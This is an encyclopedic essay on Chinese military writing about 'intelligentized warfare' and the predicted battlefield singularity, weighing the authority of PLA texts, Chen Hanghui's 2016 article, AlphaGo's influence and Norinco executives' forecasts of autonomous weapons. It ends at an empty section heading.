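# Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare and the predicted battlefield singularity

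## The vocabulary, the institutions and how to read the texts

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争, *zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call a coming form of war in which artificial intelligence (AI) is used throughout weapons, command and support. Since 2016 some Chinese military authors have also predicted that such combat will become too fast for human thought, so machines will have to make most battlefield decisions. Foreign analysts call that point the battlefield singularity. The authors range from academy lecturers to arms-industry executives, and few can commit the PLA to anything. An author who raises the prospect of machine command may also be arguing for something else, such as better software for commanders who stay in charge.

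The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the Chinese state. In *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, Wirth (2025) makes this central to his account of how the PLA works. The Party commands it through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Many of the writers who matter here work at two institutions under the Commission, the Academy of Military Sciences, which does research, and the National Defense University, which trains senior officers. The Commission's newspaper, PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*), publishes their arguments and those of others on its theory pages.

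### From mechanized to intelligentized war

PLA theorists sort modern war into stages. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a survey from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, starts with the 2013 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook in which Academy of Military Sciences scholars reduced war to materials, energy and information. In mechanized warfare an army uses materials and energy to destroy men and equipment. In informatized warfare information matters most: an army joins its forces through networks and can paralyse an enemy's chain of command by cyberattack without blowing anything up. The government's 2015 defence white paper told the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars", and the 2019 edition added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". (Translators also write "informationized" and "intelligentised";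 the Chinese terms are the same.)

The stages overlap in practice. The Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai reports that the Party's Central Committee called in 2020 for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, so the PLA is buying modern equipment, networking it and adding AI at the same time. Beijing has not clearly defined any of the three terms, so the magazine infers that mechanization means modern equipment and that informatization resembles what the American military calls network-centric warfare.

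No law or white paper defines intelligentized warfare, as Toyo Keizai and the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, both note. Both instead use much the same definition, from Li Minghai, a senior colonel who teaches at the National Defense University. NIDS's *The PLA's awareness of intelligent warfare* (2019) uses it too. Li defines intelligentized warfare as "integrated warfare based on IoT (Internet of Things) systems", waged with intelligentized weapons and methods suited to them on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. The cognitive domain covers what people perceive and believe.

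Li's definition covers equipment and places but not who decides. A navy could satisfy every clause of it and still require an officer's approval for each shot, so forecasting intelligentized warfare does not mean forecasting machine command. Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the same university define intelligentized warfare more briefly as war "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods", which also leaves open who decides. Without an official text to settle the meaning, interpretations vary widely. According to a Japanese army research paper published by the Japan Ministry of Defense, the core of the Chinese idea is direct control of the enemy's will, from presidents and legislators down to commanders and citizens, which would make the speed of combat almost a side issue.

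Chinese authors also disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is a break from informatized warfare. Li Minghai ties each form of war to the way people produce things, from handicraft and spears through factories and tanks to the information industry, and expects a new form once AI replaces the human brain in calculation. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's Army Infantry College called intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare", an advance within the present stage. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering took a middle position, arguing that AI is a kind of information technology but might still change war as much as nuclear weapons did, depending on how it develops. Iida traces the disagreement to different expectations of AI. Those who expect it to match or pass human intelligence fairly soon see a break, while those who expect a slow-growing assistant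 see continuity. These expectations also affect views of the battlefield singularity, since an author who thinks AI will remain an assistant has little reason to expect it to take over command.

### Speed, and where the human stands

Arguments about speed usually rest on the OODA loop, devised by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. A combatant observes, orients (works out what the observation means), decides and acts, then starts again with the changed situation. Each side tries to complete its loop faster than its opponent, because an order is of little use once the situation it was meant for has passed.

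A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second will reach a ship ninety seconds after it comes over the radar horizon 27 kilometres away. The radar observes the missile, and software orients by classifying the track as a missile and calculating where it will hit. A person or a machine then has to decide to fire before an interceptor leaves the launcher.

With a human *in the loop*, an officer must approve each interceptor before it launches. With a human *on the loop*, the system fires by itself, but she watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, she switches the system to automatic and takes no part once it is running.

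If ten missiles arrive together, the officer has nine seconds for each. An officer who must approve every shot may lose the ship. An officer with a veto has hardly any time to use it, so she is effectively out of the loop even though she is formally on it. Writers who predict a battlefield singularity claim, roughly, that this problem will spread from the ship to most of the battlefield.

It need not spread evenly, though, because missile defence is a *tactical* matter: what a ship or a battery does in contact with the enemy. The *operational* level, which the PLA calls the campaign, concerns how a commander arranges many such fights towards one result. *Strategic* decisions include when to start and stop fighting. Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Sciences drew these lines in PLA Daily in April 2019, and Iida summarises what they would hand over at each level:

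| Level | What Yuan and co-authors would give to AI | What they would keep for people |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence | Cases of high political sensitivity, special objectives or a complex environment |
| Campaign | Part of the authority over planning, assigning tasks, choosing targets and allocating resources | The rest of that authority |
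| Strategic | An auxiliary role | Personnel, the timing of the start and end of combat, weapons that can kill on a large scale, and the final decision |

They added that people should keep the final strategic decision even if AI improves rapidly. Because tactical decisions vastly outnumber strategic ones, an author can write without contradiction that machines will make most battlefield decisions and that people will make every decision that determines a war's outcome. If a quotation leaves out which level of decision is meant, a proposal about air defence can sound like one about starting wars.

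### How much authority a text carries

The documents that would settle most questions are secret. China's formal military strategy, the "military strategic guidelines", has not been public in recent years. Finkelstein had to rely on what he calls "informed speculation" for parts of *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, a study of how the services are to fight together. According to Wirth, published Chinese analyses and media reports are above all ways of communicating with the Party leadership or on its behalf.

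**Party documents and government white papers** come first because they state what the leadership has agreed to say. They are also written for an audience. Chang Ching, a researcher at the Society for Strategic Studies in Taiwan, advised reading the 2015 white paper as a guide to how Beijing wants the world to see the PLA. He considered it necessary but far from sufficient for studying the PLA's strategic thinking.

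**Academy textbooks** come next. The most important is the *Science of Military Strategy*, which both the Academy and the National Defense University have issued in several editions. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University examined the Chinese university's 2020 revision in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief. He calls such books "doctrinal teaching materials" for officers of senior colonel rank and above, and says that they are not doctrine "per se". They still carry weight, because the writers probably had access to secret documents, including the strategic guidelines, and because a drafting team under a lieutenant general coordinated the chapters, which kept any one writer from inserting a private theory. Mattis, in *Observations on PLA Studies*, passes on a more general test from the research organisation CNA. An authoritative PLA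 book is likely to have principal editors and an editorial committee instead of individually named authors, and the relevant departments will have coordinated it.

Scholars disagree even about high-ranking texts. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the 2020 textbook as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant picture of future conflict. Wuthnow saw more attention to the subject but no fundamental rethinking of strategy. The wording he quotes, "intelligentized features of informationized local wars", favours his reading, because the older term still names the war and the newer one describes some of its features.

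***China Military Science***, the Academy's journal, is less authoritative than the textbooks because individuals sign its articles and answer for them, but more authoritative than the newspapers because officers write in it at length for other specialists, sometimes about policy. In 2017, for example, Luo Derong used it to set out his understanding of the military strategic guideline in force at the time.

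**PLA Daily theory articles** make up the largest part of the material on machine command, and their authority depends heavily on the byline. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, identified which Chinese statements speak for the regime. The only newspaper pieces that do are editorials and articles signed "commentator" in People's Daily, the Party's own paper. PLA Daily's editorials and commentator articles speak for PLA Daily as an institution, which is at least a step further from the centre. Godwin and Miller don't count signed articles in People's Daily as authoritative, so it would be odd to give a lecturer's signed essay in PLA Daily more authority. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) draws the same line between work that a committee produces or approves and work by a named scholar or Party member. Godwin and Miller built their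 scheme to detect threats of force in a crisis, so it fits military theory only by extension, but the distinction between institutional and personal statements carries over well enough.

**Books by individuals** rank lower again, by the CNA rule. **Remarks by arms-industry executives** rank lowest, because executives do not command troops or write doctrine, and their firms profit if the PLA believes that unmanned weapons will dominate future wars. An executive may still turn out to be right, since the ranking measures how far a text commits the PLA, not how good its forecast is.

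PLA Daily's editors check articles against Party and military positions, but publication shows only that they found a view acceptable to print, not that the Commission has adopted it. In January 2019 the paper published an article in which Li Minghai predicted that AI might make strategic decisions without human involvement if neural networks advanced further. That April it published the article by Yuan and his co-authors, who wanted people to keep the final strategic decision however fast AI improved. These views cannot both have been the PLA's position. Approved material can even embarrass the PLA. Wirth describes how professional journals and official media repeatedly published the "five incapables", a list of things PLA commanders could not do, including judging a situation and making timely decisions.

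### Four questions for every text

Rank tells a reader whose view a text may represent. To find out what the view is, the chapters that follow put the same questions to each author:

1. Does the author assert the claim or report someone else's?
2. Which decisions pass to machines?
3. Is there a date or a condition?
4. What does the author want done as a result?

PLA authors study the American military closely, so readers often have to ask whose claim a text is presenting. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("digitization") observed in 2017 that early Chinese thinking on AI in war was still speculative and drew on study of American programmes, including the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort to regain a technological lead. A sentence about machines taking command may therefore describe what a Chinese author thinks Americans intend.

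An author *expects* wider machine authority if he says in his own voice that it will come and for which decisions. He *invokes* it if he mentions it to support another point. Any dates and conditions he gives show how firmly he expects it, and his recommendation usually shows why he brings it up. If he wants officers to prepare to give up particular decisions, he probably believes the forecast. If he asks for more training or better staff software, he may be using the forecast to make the request sound urgent.

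In a 2019 article in China National Defense Daily, again in Iida's summary, Dong Jianmin invokes the premise of the battlefield singularity. He argues that the human brain cannot absorb fast-changing battle data, and that decisions which rest on commanders alone will come too late to be of use. But he concludes that this creates a need for a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or proposes plans while a person decides. Yuan and his two co-authors expect the singularity at the tactical level. They say that the transfer of tactical authority is already speeding up, and they want command systems to have the authority to act in air, missile and network defence. They expect nothing of the kind at the strategic level, so whether a text invokes or expects the singularity has to be judged separately for each level of decision.

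Li Minghai's article is harder to classify. He writes in his own voice, and his claim concerns strategic decisions, the boldest choice available. But he gives no date, and everything he expects depends on advances in neural networks that nobody had achieved when he wrote. Most of the uncertainty is about whether those advances will happen.

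## Chen Hanghui's 2016 article and the claim that combat will outrun human thought

On 18 March 2016 China Military Online, the PLA's official news site, published a signed opinion article by Chen Hanghui titled "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game". Three days earlier AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had finished a five-game Go match in Seoul, beating the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Chen predicted a "singularity" in combat, and the American analyst Elsa Kania later brought the prediction to foreign readers. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, places him at the Nanjing Army Command College, one of the PLA's officer schools, but gives no rank or post.

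### The argument step by step

In Kania's summary, Chen argues that each side uses AI, and joins people more closely to machines, in order to decide faster than the other and take the initiative. Combat speeds up until the human mind can no longer follow it, which is the point Chen calls the singularity (奇点, *qidian*). Commanders then have to move from being in the loop to being on the loop, where they keep ultimate authority but don't take part in every decision. Armies reorganise to match, so that intelligent machines do most of the fighting while people plan, administer and command.

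Chen's commanders therefore still have a role after the singularity. Like the officer under missile attack, they could not veto individual decisions at that speed, so their authority must lie in slower decisions, such as choosing the mission, writing the machines' rules before the fight, or ordering the whole system to stop. Kania doesn't say which of these Chen had in mind.

She also reports no date for the singularity, and no condition except that AI and human-machine integration keep speeding up decisions. The decisions that pass to machines are those made "in combat", which suggests the tactical level but does not rule out the campaign level. She paraphrases the passage without quoting it, so it is hard to know how firmly Chen made the claim. Her wording is cautious (the human mind "could prove unable to keep pace"), but the caution may be hers. On her account, Chen expects machines to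 gain wider authority over combat decisions, but she does not report what he wanted the PLA to do about it.

The word "singularity" was already in fashion. *The Singularity Arrives*, published in the Chinese journal Science & Technology Review just after the Seoul match, criticized several years of hype about it. The essay gave the broad meaning as the moment when AI matches human intelligence in every respect and passes it, but favored a narrower one, the moment when a program can produce a more powerful program than itself. After that, machines would improve explosively and people would no longer lead the process.

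Chen's singularity requires neither of these. A machine that can do only one task can still do it faster than a person, and many already do. Kania notes that air defence and shipborne missile defence already rely on a high degree of automation. In those jobs, combat outran human thought some time ago, without any machine matching human intelligence. Chen claims that the same will happen to combat generally.

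### AlphaGo and the comparison between Go and war

AlphaGo made that wider claim easier to believe, because Go looks more like generalship than shooting down a missile does. Kania writes that the match seemed to capture the PLA's imagination "at the highest levels". *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and the "intelligentization" of command, with participants from the Academy of Military Sciences, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. In January 2017 Yuan Yi of the Academy of Military Sciences asked in a headline whether AI would command future wars. That May AlphaGo beat the Chinese world champion Ke Jie at Wuzhen. In *AlphaGo and Beyond*, Kania (2017) connects both victories with the Chinese military's interest in intelligentized warfare.

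Two weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao asked in PLA Daily whether AI could replace commanders. They compared the board to the battlefield, the game to the art of war and the player to a commander. But Go players see the whole board, follow fixed rules and take turns, while a commander sees only part of the field, often through reports that the enemy has tried to falsify, and the enemy can act at any time. The essay in Science & Technology Review reported that most scientists thought AI had overtaken people only in a few fields with clear goals and rules.

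The comparison also gives no evidence that combat will become too fast for people, which is a claim about weapons, sensors and how quickly an enemy reacts. Lee Sedol had two hours of thinking time in each game, plus a minute a move once that ran out. He lost because AlphaGo chose better moves, and he would probably have lost with twice the time. The match was therefore evidence that a machine can judge a complicated position well. Chen's argument requires both that machines judge well and that combat leaves people too little time to think. An army gains little by handing decisions to machines that are fast but judge badly, and a commander who has time to think can take a machine's good advice and still decide for himself.

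Most of what PLA institutions asked for after AlphaGo fell into the second case. In August 2016 the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department, which has far more authority than an academy author, wrote in the Party journal *Seeking Truth* that AlphaGo had shown AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. It urged the PLA to build such tools into its joint command system. A June 2017 PLA Daily article proposed using AI to make training harder and less predictable, because AlphaGo had surprised its human opponents with unfamiliar tactics. Both texts cite AlphaGo in calling for better equipment for people. Among civilians, the game prompted other responses, such as a commentary calling for an international law on AI weapons, which the Shanghai-based English-language magazine Sixth Tone carried after Ke Jie's defeat.

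### A staff with more decisions than it can make

Invented figures can illustrate the claim about speed. Suppose a headquarters staff needs 30 seconds for each decision, so it can make 120 an hour, but combat requires 400 an hour. After 15 minutes, 100 decisions have arrived and the staff has made 30. The last of the remaining 70 will wait 35 minutes. After an hour, 280 are waiting and the last will wait two hours and twenty minutes, so most of the staff's answers will concern situations that no longer exist.

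Now suppose that the commander writes rules under which machines settle some of the decisions themselves.

| Share that machines settle | Decisions left for the staff each hour | Waiting after 15 minutes | Wait for the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 70 | 35 minutes |
| 50 per cent | 200 | 20 | 10 minutes |
| 70 per cent | 120 | 0 | None |
| 80 per cent | 80 | 0 | None |

If the staff hands over 80 per cent of decisions, it keeps up and has time to spare, which it will need because real decisions arrive in bursts. The break-even point is 70 per cent, so the staff in this headquarters must give up most decisions by number unless something else changes. The singularity argument is most persuasive in a case like this, and the arrangement resembles Chen's idea of a commander on the loop.

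The conclusion depends heavily on these figures, though. If combat produced 150 decisions an hour instead of 400, handing a fifth of them to machines would be enough. If the commander had four such staffs and could divide the work between them, they would clear 480 an hour without delegating any decisions to machines. Decision-support software could also help by shortening the time each decision takes. However, one staff would have to spend only nine seconds on each decision to clear 400 an hour, and an officer approving a machine's proposals at that rate would probably contribute little to the decisions.

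More staff won't help with a deadline as short as a missile defence officer's, because a person who needs thirty seconds to decide may be too late even when nothing else is waiting. This is a better reason for delegation than the queue, but it applies only to decisions with deadlines that short. A campaign commander who makes twelve major decisions a day has an average of two hours for each. The decision to end a war may take weeks, and no queue forms behind it. The example supports delegating some decisions, perhaps a great many at the tactical level, but gives no reason to think that most must be delegated at every level.

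A defender of the singularity prediction could reply that the levels affect each other. If machines finish tactical fights in minutes, commanders will have to make campaign decisions sooner too. Kania also asks whether an officer is truly in the loop when machine learning has processed most of the intelligence he uses to pick a target. This difficulty arises even if nobody formally delegates a decision to machines. Machines might influence even slow, strategic decisions that people still sign, by shaping what those people know. Faster machines would not solve this problem, but giving people more time to check the information might.

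Delegation also means accepting some errors. If machines settle 320 decisions an hour and get 99 per cent of them right, they make about three mistakes an hour. A commander can live with three badly chosen radio frequencies but perhaps not with three wrongly chosen targets, so the number of decisions matters less than which ones the rules cover. An enemy will also try to raise the error rate, and a fast system working from false data will lose sooner. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Chinese authors write that attacks on electricity, networks or command centres can disrupt AI systems, and that superfluous or corrupted data may overwhelm them.

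Kania describes a PLA command culture that concentrates authority at the top and distrusts subordinates. Information technology made this worse by encouraging "skip-echelon command", in which a senior commander bypasses the headquarters below him to direct units, and even weapons, himself. Decisions then pile up waiting for him. The older remedy is to let lower-ranking officers decide more. Kania suggests that AI may appeal to the PLA as a way around such problems with people, but she also notes that leaders who won't delegate to subordinates may be just as unwilling to delegate to a machine.

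### How one article became a view of "PLA thinkers"

Kania writes in her summary that "certain PLA thinkers" anticipate the singularity, and she uses the plural again when she explains the idea. But her evidence for it comes from one author, since all four endnotes that support it in these two places refer to Chen's article. She cites other Chinese authors nearby for other points, including Yuan Yi on AlphaGo and Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya on military command in an age of intelligentization.

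The claim also becomes broader and stronger as Kania's report goes on. She first refers to "certain PLA thinkers" and, a paragraph later, to "the PLA's speculation" about a singularity. Chen predicts that commanders will move onto the loop but keep ultimate authority. Two pages later, Kania goes further than Chen, writing that there is recognition within the PLA that future warfare could require taking people *out* of the loop. She cites nobody for this.

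Kania's caveats deserve as much attention as the title. She warns early on that by "the PLA" she does not mean a leadership with unified views. In a footnote to the sentence about people out of the loop, she says that a consensus on it is unlikely. She thinks the PLA is unlikely to move soon to full autonomy, because it centralises control and because its experts see advantages in combining human and artificial intelligence. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of the two. Kania also cites Li Renbo and Huang Jin, who asked in September 2017 for "cool thinking" about AI. She describes her analysis as "necessarily somewhat speculative".

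The title of Kania's report spread more widely than the sources behind it. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute posted her summary on its website with a link to the full report. Paul Scharre, who directed the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, wrote the report's preface. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he later described a "singularity" in warfare in which AI changes battle tactics so much that people cannot keep up. Kania and Scharre are both American and worked on the same report, so his use of the term does not add a second Chinese source.

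The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* relies on a different Chinese article, which several Chinese government journals carried. The Chinese author predicts that "human fighters will fade away from the first line". The magazine put this in its headline as "Humans Are Obsolete". This prediction is different from Chen's claim about decisions, because an army could take every soldier off the front line and still have officers approve each strike from a bunker, as drone crews do.

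In later years, foreign authors had many other texts to cite. The American military publisher NDU Press (2025) counted 370 theory articles in PLA Daily in 2023, of which 132 mentioned intelligentization and 40 pointed to military decision-making as a use for AI. Iida found that the usual assumption was that officers and machines would make decisions together, each making up for what the other lacks, which is a much less dramatic prediction than a singularity.

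### Whether the idea came from American writing

If Chen was only repeating what Americans were already writing, his article is weak evidence of Chinese military thought. A good deal of evidence supports this suspicion. Kania writes that PLA researchers followed the Third Offset closely, and that the PLA seems to have taken most of its terms for joining people and machines from American writing, often without defining them clearly. PLA writers also studied Deep Green, a 2000s project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, whose software was meant to predict how a battle might develop and offer the commander options, so that he could decide faster than his enemy. Chen's title also had an American precedent. Four months earlier, Scharre (2015), in *Future of Warfare*, had told a Senate committee that some innovations change the rules of the game, though the phrase is common enough that this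 proves very little.

American authors also made the argument about speed. OODA Loop's *Future Warfare Will Not Allow Meaningful Human Control* (2017) quoted a description of the Third Offset as "the rise of the machine, and the decline of the human" in operating weapons. The speaker quoted expected software to make instantaneous decisions that traditional command systems could never match, and thought this might take at least ten years. A 2018 article from the U.S. Naval Institute predicted "hyperwar", which would unfold at speeds nobody could fully anticipate. Both came out after Chen's article, so he cannot have copied them. They show that people in both countries were reaching the same conclusion from the same premises about fast weapons, fast software and Boyd's loop.

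American officials drew a different conclusion. Sadler (2016), in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, traced the Pentagon's rethinking partly to rivals who had caught up in precision weapons. The Pentagon's answer was to team people with machines, and it saw the human as America's main advantage. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said that the US military would "never" pursue true autonomy. Chen may have taken his premise from the Third Offset, but he did not adopt Carter's promise. Robert Work, the Third Offset's main promoter, predicted that authoritarian regimes like China's would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see people as weaknesses. A reader who already believed this would think Chen's article more representative than it was.

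Of the two kinds of evidence for separate Chinese reasoning, Kania relies most on the weaker one. She expects the PLA's approach to diverge from the American one because the PLA treats war as a science, lets technology shape its tactics, distrusts its personnel and cares more about AI for senior commanders. These are reasons the PLA might act differently, but they do not show that Chen or anyone else reasoned from them to a singularity.

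Chinese authors' own writing is better evidence. Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University was writing about a form of intelligentized warfare in the early 2000s, long before the Third Offset or AlphaGo, although in January 2016 he too was writing about the American strategy. A 2010 article on drone control in a journal of the National University of Defense Technology already distinguished between people in the loop and people on the loop. The comparison of Go with command also owes little to the Pentagon. The PLA therefore had its own interest in intelligent machines and its own reasons to take AlphaGo seriously, but Chinese and American writers shared much of the vocabulary and probably the argument about speed. Everything in Chen's idea of the singularity, as Kania describes it, could have come from an American author.

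In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Form of War* (2020), the Chinese civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong agreed with Chen that AI speeds up Boyd's loop, but concluded that war would still be informatized, only fought with intelligent units. They regarded current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules, and expected it to produce cheaper unmanned units and more flexible, less centralised networks at the tactical and campaign levels.

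## Arms-industry forecasts of war without people

Jia and Wang expected AI to give armies cheaper unmanned units. Two years earlier, Zeng Yi, an executive at Norinco, a state-owned company that makes weapons for the PLA, had made a stronger prediction: "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." He was speaking on 25 October 2018 at the Xiangshan Forum, a yearly conference in Beijing where China's defence ministry hosts foreign officials and researchers. He also predicted that lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's approval, would be commonplace by 2025. Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security reported the speech in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019).

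### What Zeng predicted

According to Allen, Norinco was then the third largest arms company in China and the ninth largest in the world by revenue. Zeng made three predictions of his own and was more sure of some than of others.

| Zeng's prediction | What passes to machines | Date | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will fight on future battlefields | The fighting, though people elsewhere could still choose the targets | None | "will" |
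| Lethal autonomous weapons will be commonplace | The choice of at least some targets | 2025 | Firm; his company was "sure about the direction" |
| An "AI cluster" will dominate a command structure that humans now dominate | Command, at a level he didn't name | None | "may" |

Zeng expects machines to gain authority over individual attacks, but he only raises the possibility that they will command, which is his most far-reaching prediction. He compared today's mechanized equipment to the human hand and future AI systems to the brain but did not elaborate, so it is unclear whether he meant command of a battery of guns or of a whole campaign.

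Claudio Bertolotti, who attended with the Italian delegation as head of research at Italy's Military Centre for Strategic Studies, gave a milder account of the same speech in *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare*. He reported that AI would increasingly influence command and control, and that automatic systems would increasingly take a leading role, "particularly in training and direct combat". He mentions neither an empty battlefield nor 2025. He and Allen were probably reporting the same words when Allen has Zeng calling "intelligence supremacy" the core of future warfare and Bertolotti writes "supremacy in the intelligence sector", which sounds like a remark about spying.

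Bertolotti covered five speakers in a short article, so his silence is weak evidence against Allen's version. Allen was well placed to hear the speech because he spoke in the same session. The organisers had invited such predictions by asking Allen's panel where AI "will most probably replace human being", according to the programme in NATO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Conduct of Warfare*. Two witnesses support the general direction of Zeng's forecast, but only Allen reports the date and the prediction of a battlefield without people, and he cites no transcript.

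Allen also overstates the speech's significance. He treats it as a statement of Zeng's company's "(and China's)" expectations, although an arms executive cannot speak for China. He then calls Zeng's claims about command consistent with broader military thinking, citing the Joint Staff Department's 2016 article on AlphaGo. But an officer could want the decision-support tools the department requested in that article and still reject putting an AI cluster in charge.

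### The 2025 forecast against the weapons of 2025 and 2026

Whether Zeng was right depends partly on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. If the term covers every weapon that can pick and engage a target once switched on, automatic missile defences qualify, and such weapons were common before he spoke. The definition that China presented to the United Nations in April 2018 is at the other extreme. Allen considered it so narrow that a ban based on it would be "both unnecessary and useless". By that definition, the forecast has almost certainly failed.

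A more useful test is whether armed forces now commonly have weapons that find and attack soldiers or vehicles without a person approving each attack. That requires weapons that work, units that have many of them, and commanders who let them run unsupervised.

Some manufacturers claimed early on to have met the first condition. Ziyan, a Chinese drone maker, advertised that its 38-kilogram Blowfish A2 helicopter drone could autonomously carry out "targeted precision strikes" with the customer's choice of missiles or machine guns. It sold the drone to the United Arab Emirates. But an advertisement doesn't show how the buyer uses the drone, and Allen noted that operators still controlled many drones of that generation remotely. Kania's *"AI weapons" in China's military innovation* (Brookings, 2020) was similarly cautious, describing weapons as "described or advertised" as autonomous. By 2023,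 Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve?* found that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones seemed to think the PLA was "far from implementing revolutionary uses of defense AI".

The evidence from around Zeng's deadline consists mostly of displays. Defense One (2025) reported that Norinco showed ten new AI-enabled combat systems at the Zhuhai air show in 2024. In September 2025 the PLA paraded unmanned and AI-based weapons through Beijing, and the state broadcaster CGTN covered them in *China's AI military upgrade explained* (2025). The parade shows that the PLA has some of these weapons and wants the world to know it, but not that they are common in ordinary units or that the drones on display are allowed to kill without an officer's permission.

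Other evidence against the forecast is indirect. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a paper from Taiwan's defence ministry think tank, Chai and Hsieh (2024) concluded that American technology restrictions and other problems would keep China behind the United States in military AI for some time. They thought the PLA could compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of combat or by finding new tactics for equipment it already has. Such a lag doesn't refute Zeng, because he never said that China would lead, and a crude weapon that attacks anything shaped like a tank doesn't need advanced AI.

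Zeng was right that arms makers would routinely sell unmanned weapons with some AI and that armies would show them off. The public evidence does not support his claim that weapons with the authority to kill would be commonplace by 2025. His prediction that nobody will fight on future battlefields has no deadline, so it cannot be proved wrong by what has happened so far.

### What Norinco stood to gain

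Norinco would profit if armies believed Zeng. A profile for its graduate school describes it as the only big Chinese arms group that supplies the army, navy, air force, rocket force, information support force and armed police. It makes tanks, artillery and air-defence weapons for the army, and "intelligent" munitions for the other services too. At the end of 2024 it had assets of 578 billion yuan and 223,000 employees, with more than 100 subsidiaries and offices abroad in over 70 countries and regions. The forum was a good place to find customers, since more than 500 delegates from 67 countries attended, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2018). Huanqiu also reported that AI's effect on war was on the agenda for the first time.

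Zeng also told them that AI would "bring about a leapfrog development" in military technology. This implies that an army behind in stealth aircraft and carriers should buy the next generation of weapons instead of catching up in the present one, which would require many new orders. Allen doesn't report Zeng asking for any particular purchase or change in command, so this is the closest thing to a recommendation in the speech.

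Norinco has a mixed commercial interest in this forecast, because it also earns money from crewed tanks, which a battlefield without people would make obsolete. A salesman who only wanted to protect existing business would be unlikely to predict this, but he might if he expected his own firm to build the replacements.

An arms executive may also know more than an academy lecturer about which weapons will soon be ready, since his engineers are building them, so I would give Zeng's view on that question some weight. But he has no such advantage in predicting how much authority commanders will give the weapons or how many a government will buy, and whether they become "commonplace" depends on both.

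The systems Norinco sold six years later were more modest than those forecast in the speech. One of the systems at Zhuhai, the AI-Enabled Synthetic Brigade, combined swarming drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) with new armoured vehicles and electronic warfare equipment. Another was a command system whose selling point, according to Defense One, was "real-time situational awareness", or an up-to-date picture of the battle. Such a picture is most useful to somebody who still has to decide what to do, which makes the system very different from an AI cluster that runs the battle itself.

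### Wu Mingxi's unmanned war

Zeng's colleague Wu Mingxi wrote a whole book on unmanned war. His author notes describe him as a chief scientist at Norinco and deputy secretary-general of its science and technology committee. *Intelligent Warfare* (Wu, 2022) runs to 434 pages in Routledge's English edition, with one part on theory and another on strategic and tactical applications. The National Defense Industry Press published the Chinese original in 2020. The Chinese subtitle, *AI junshi changxiang*, means something like "imagining freely about AI and the military", but the English edition uses the more sober "Prospects of Military Development in the Age of AI". Readers of the translation could easily mistake a partly speculative book for a forecast.

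The publisher's description is also cautiously worded. Wu "envisions a possible future" in which opponents fight through virtual and unmanned systems, which "may help avoid the brutality and high death toll" of traditional war. He explores the possibility of "civilized warfare" and concludes by asking whether there is a bright future. The description gives no dates for any of this and does not specify who would authorise an attack.

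War through unmanned systems could leave people with very different amounts of control. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army sends fifty drones against a supply depot:

- **Full human control.** Fifty operators fly the drones from a bunker, and each one chooses a target and fires. No soldier is at the front, but the army needs as many people as before.
- **Limited control.** One officer names the depot as the objective. The drones find their own way and propose targets, and she approves each attack. At ten seconds apiece, fifty approvals take her more than eight minutes, which may be too long if the lorries are leaving.
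- **People set the rules and machines act.** Before the attack, officers write down what the drones may hit, in which area, how far they must stay from a hospital and when they must break off. Nobody approves anything after launch.

Wu's unmanned war, as the publisher describes it, could take any of these forms. Only the last resembles what Chen meant by a singularity, because it is the only one in which people don't have to keep up with the speed of combat. It also requires officers to make the difficult decisions in advance, when they write the rules. They have plenty of time to think, but they must foresee situations that they could have looked at directly under full control, such as a lorry full of refugees. An enemy who learns the rules can also exploit them, for example by storing ammunition next to a hospital.

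Wu's examples support the case for unmanned combat better than the case for machine command. They include the tracking of Osama bin Laden, the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, the remote assassination of Iranian nuclear scientists and the drone war over Nagorno-Karabakh. In each of the killings, people in government chose the victim and ordered the attack. Technology let the attackers find their targets or strike from further away, but soldiers still killed bin Laden in person at his house.

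Norinco's interest in selling unmanned weapons is a reason for caution about Wu's book as well as Zeng's speech, though a chief scientist should also know the technology well. His hope for less bloody wars is also open to doubt, because each war might kill fewer soldiers while the number of wars went up. Huang reports in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable* that a retired Chinese major general at a later forum agreed that robots would spare human lives but warned that they would also make war easier. A Chinese official had made much the same point to Allen in 2018, when he worried that states would attack more readily if they risked no casualties.

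### What officers accept and what they dispute

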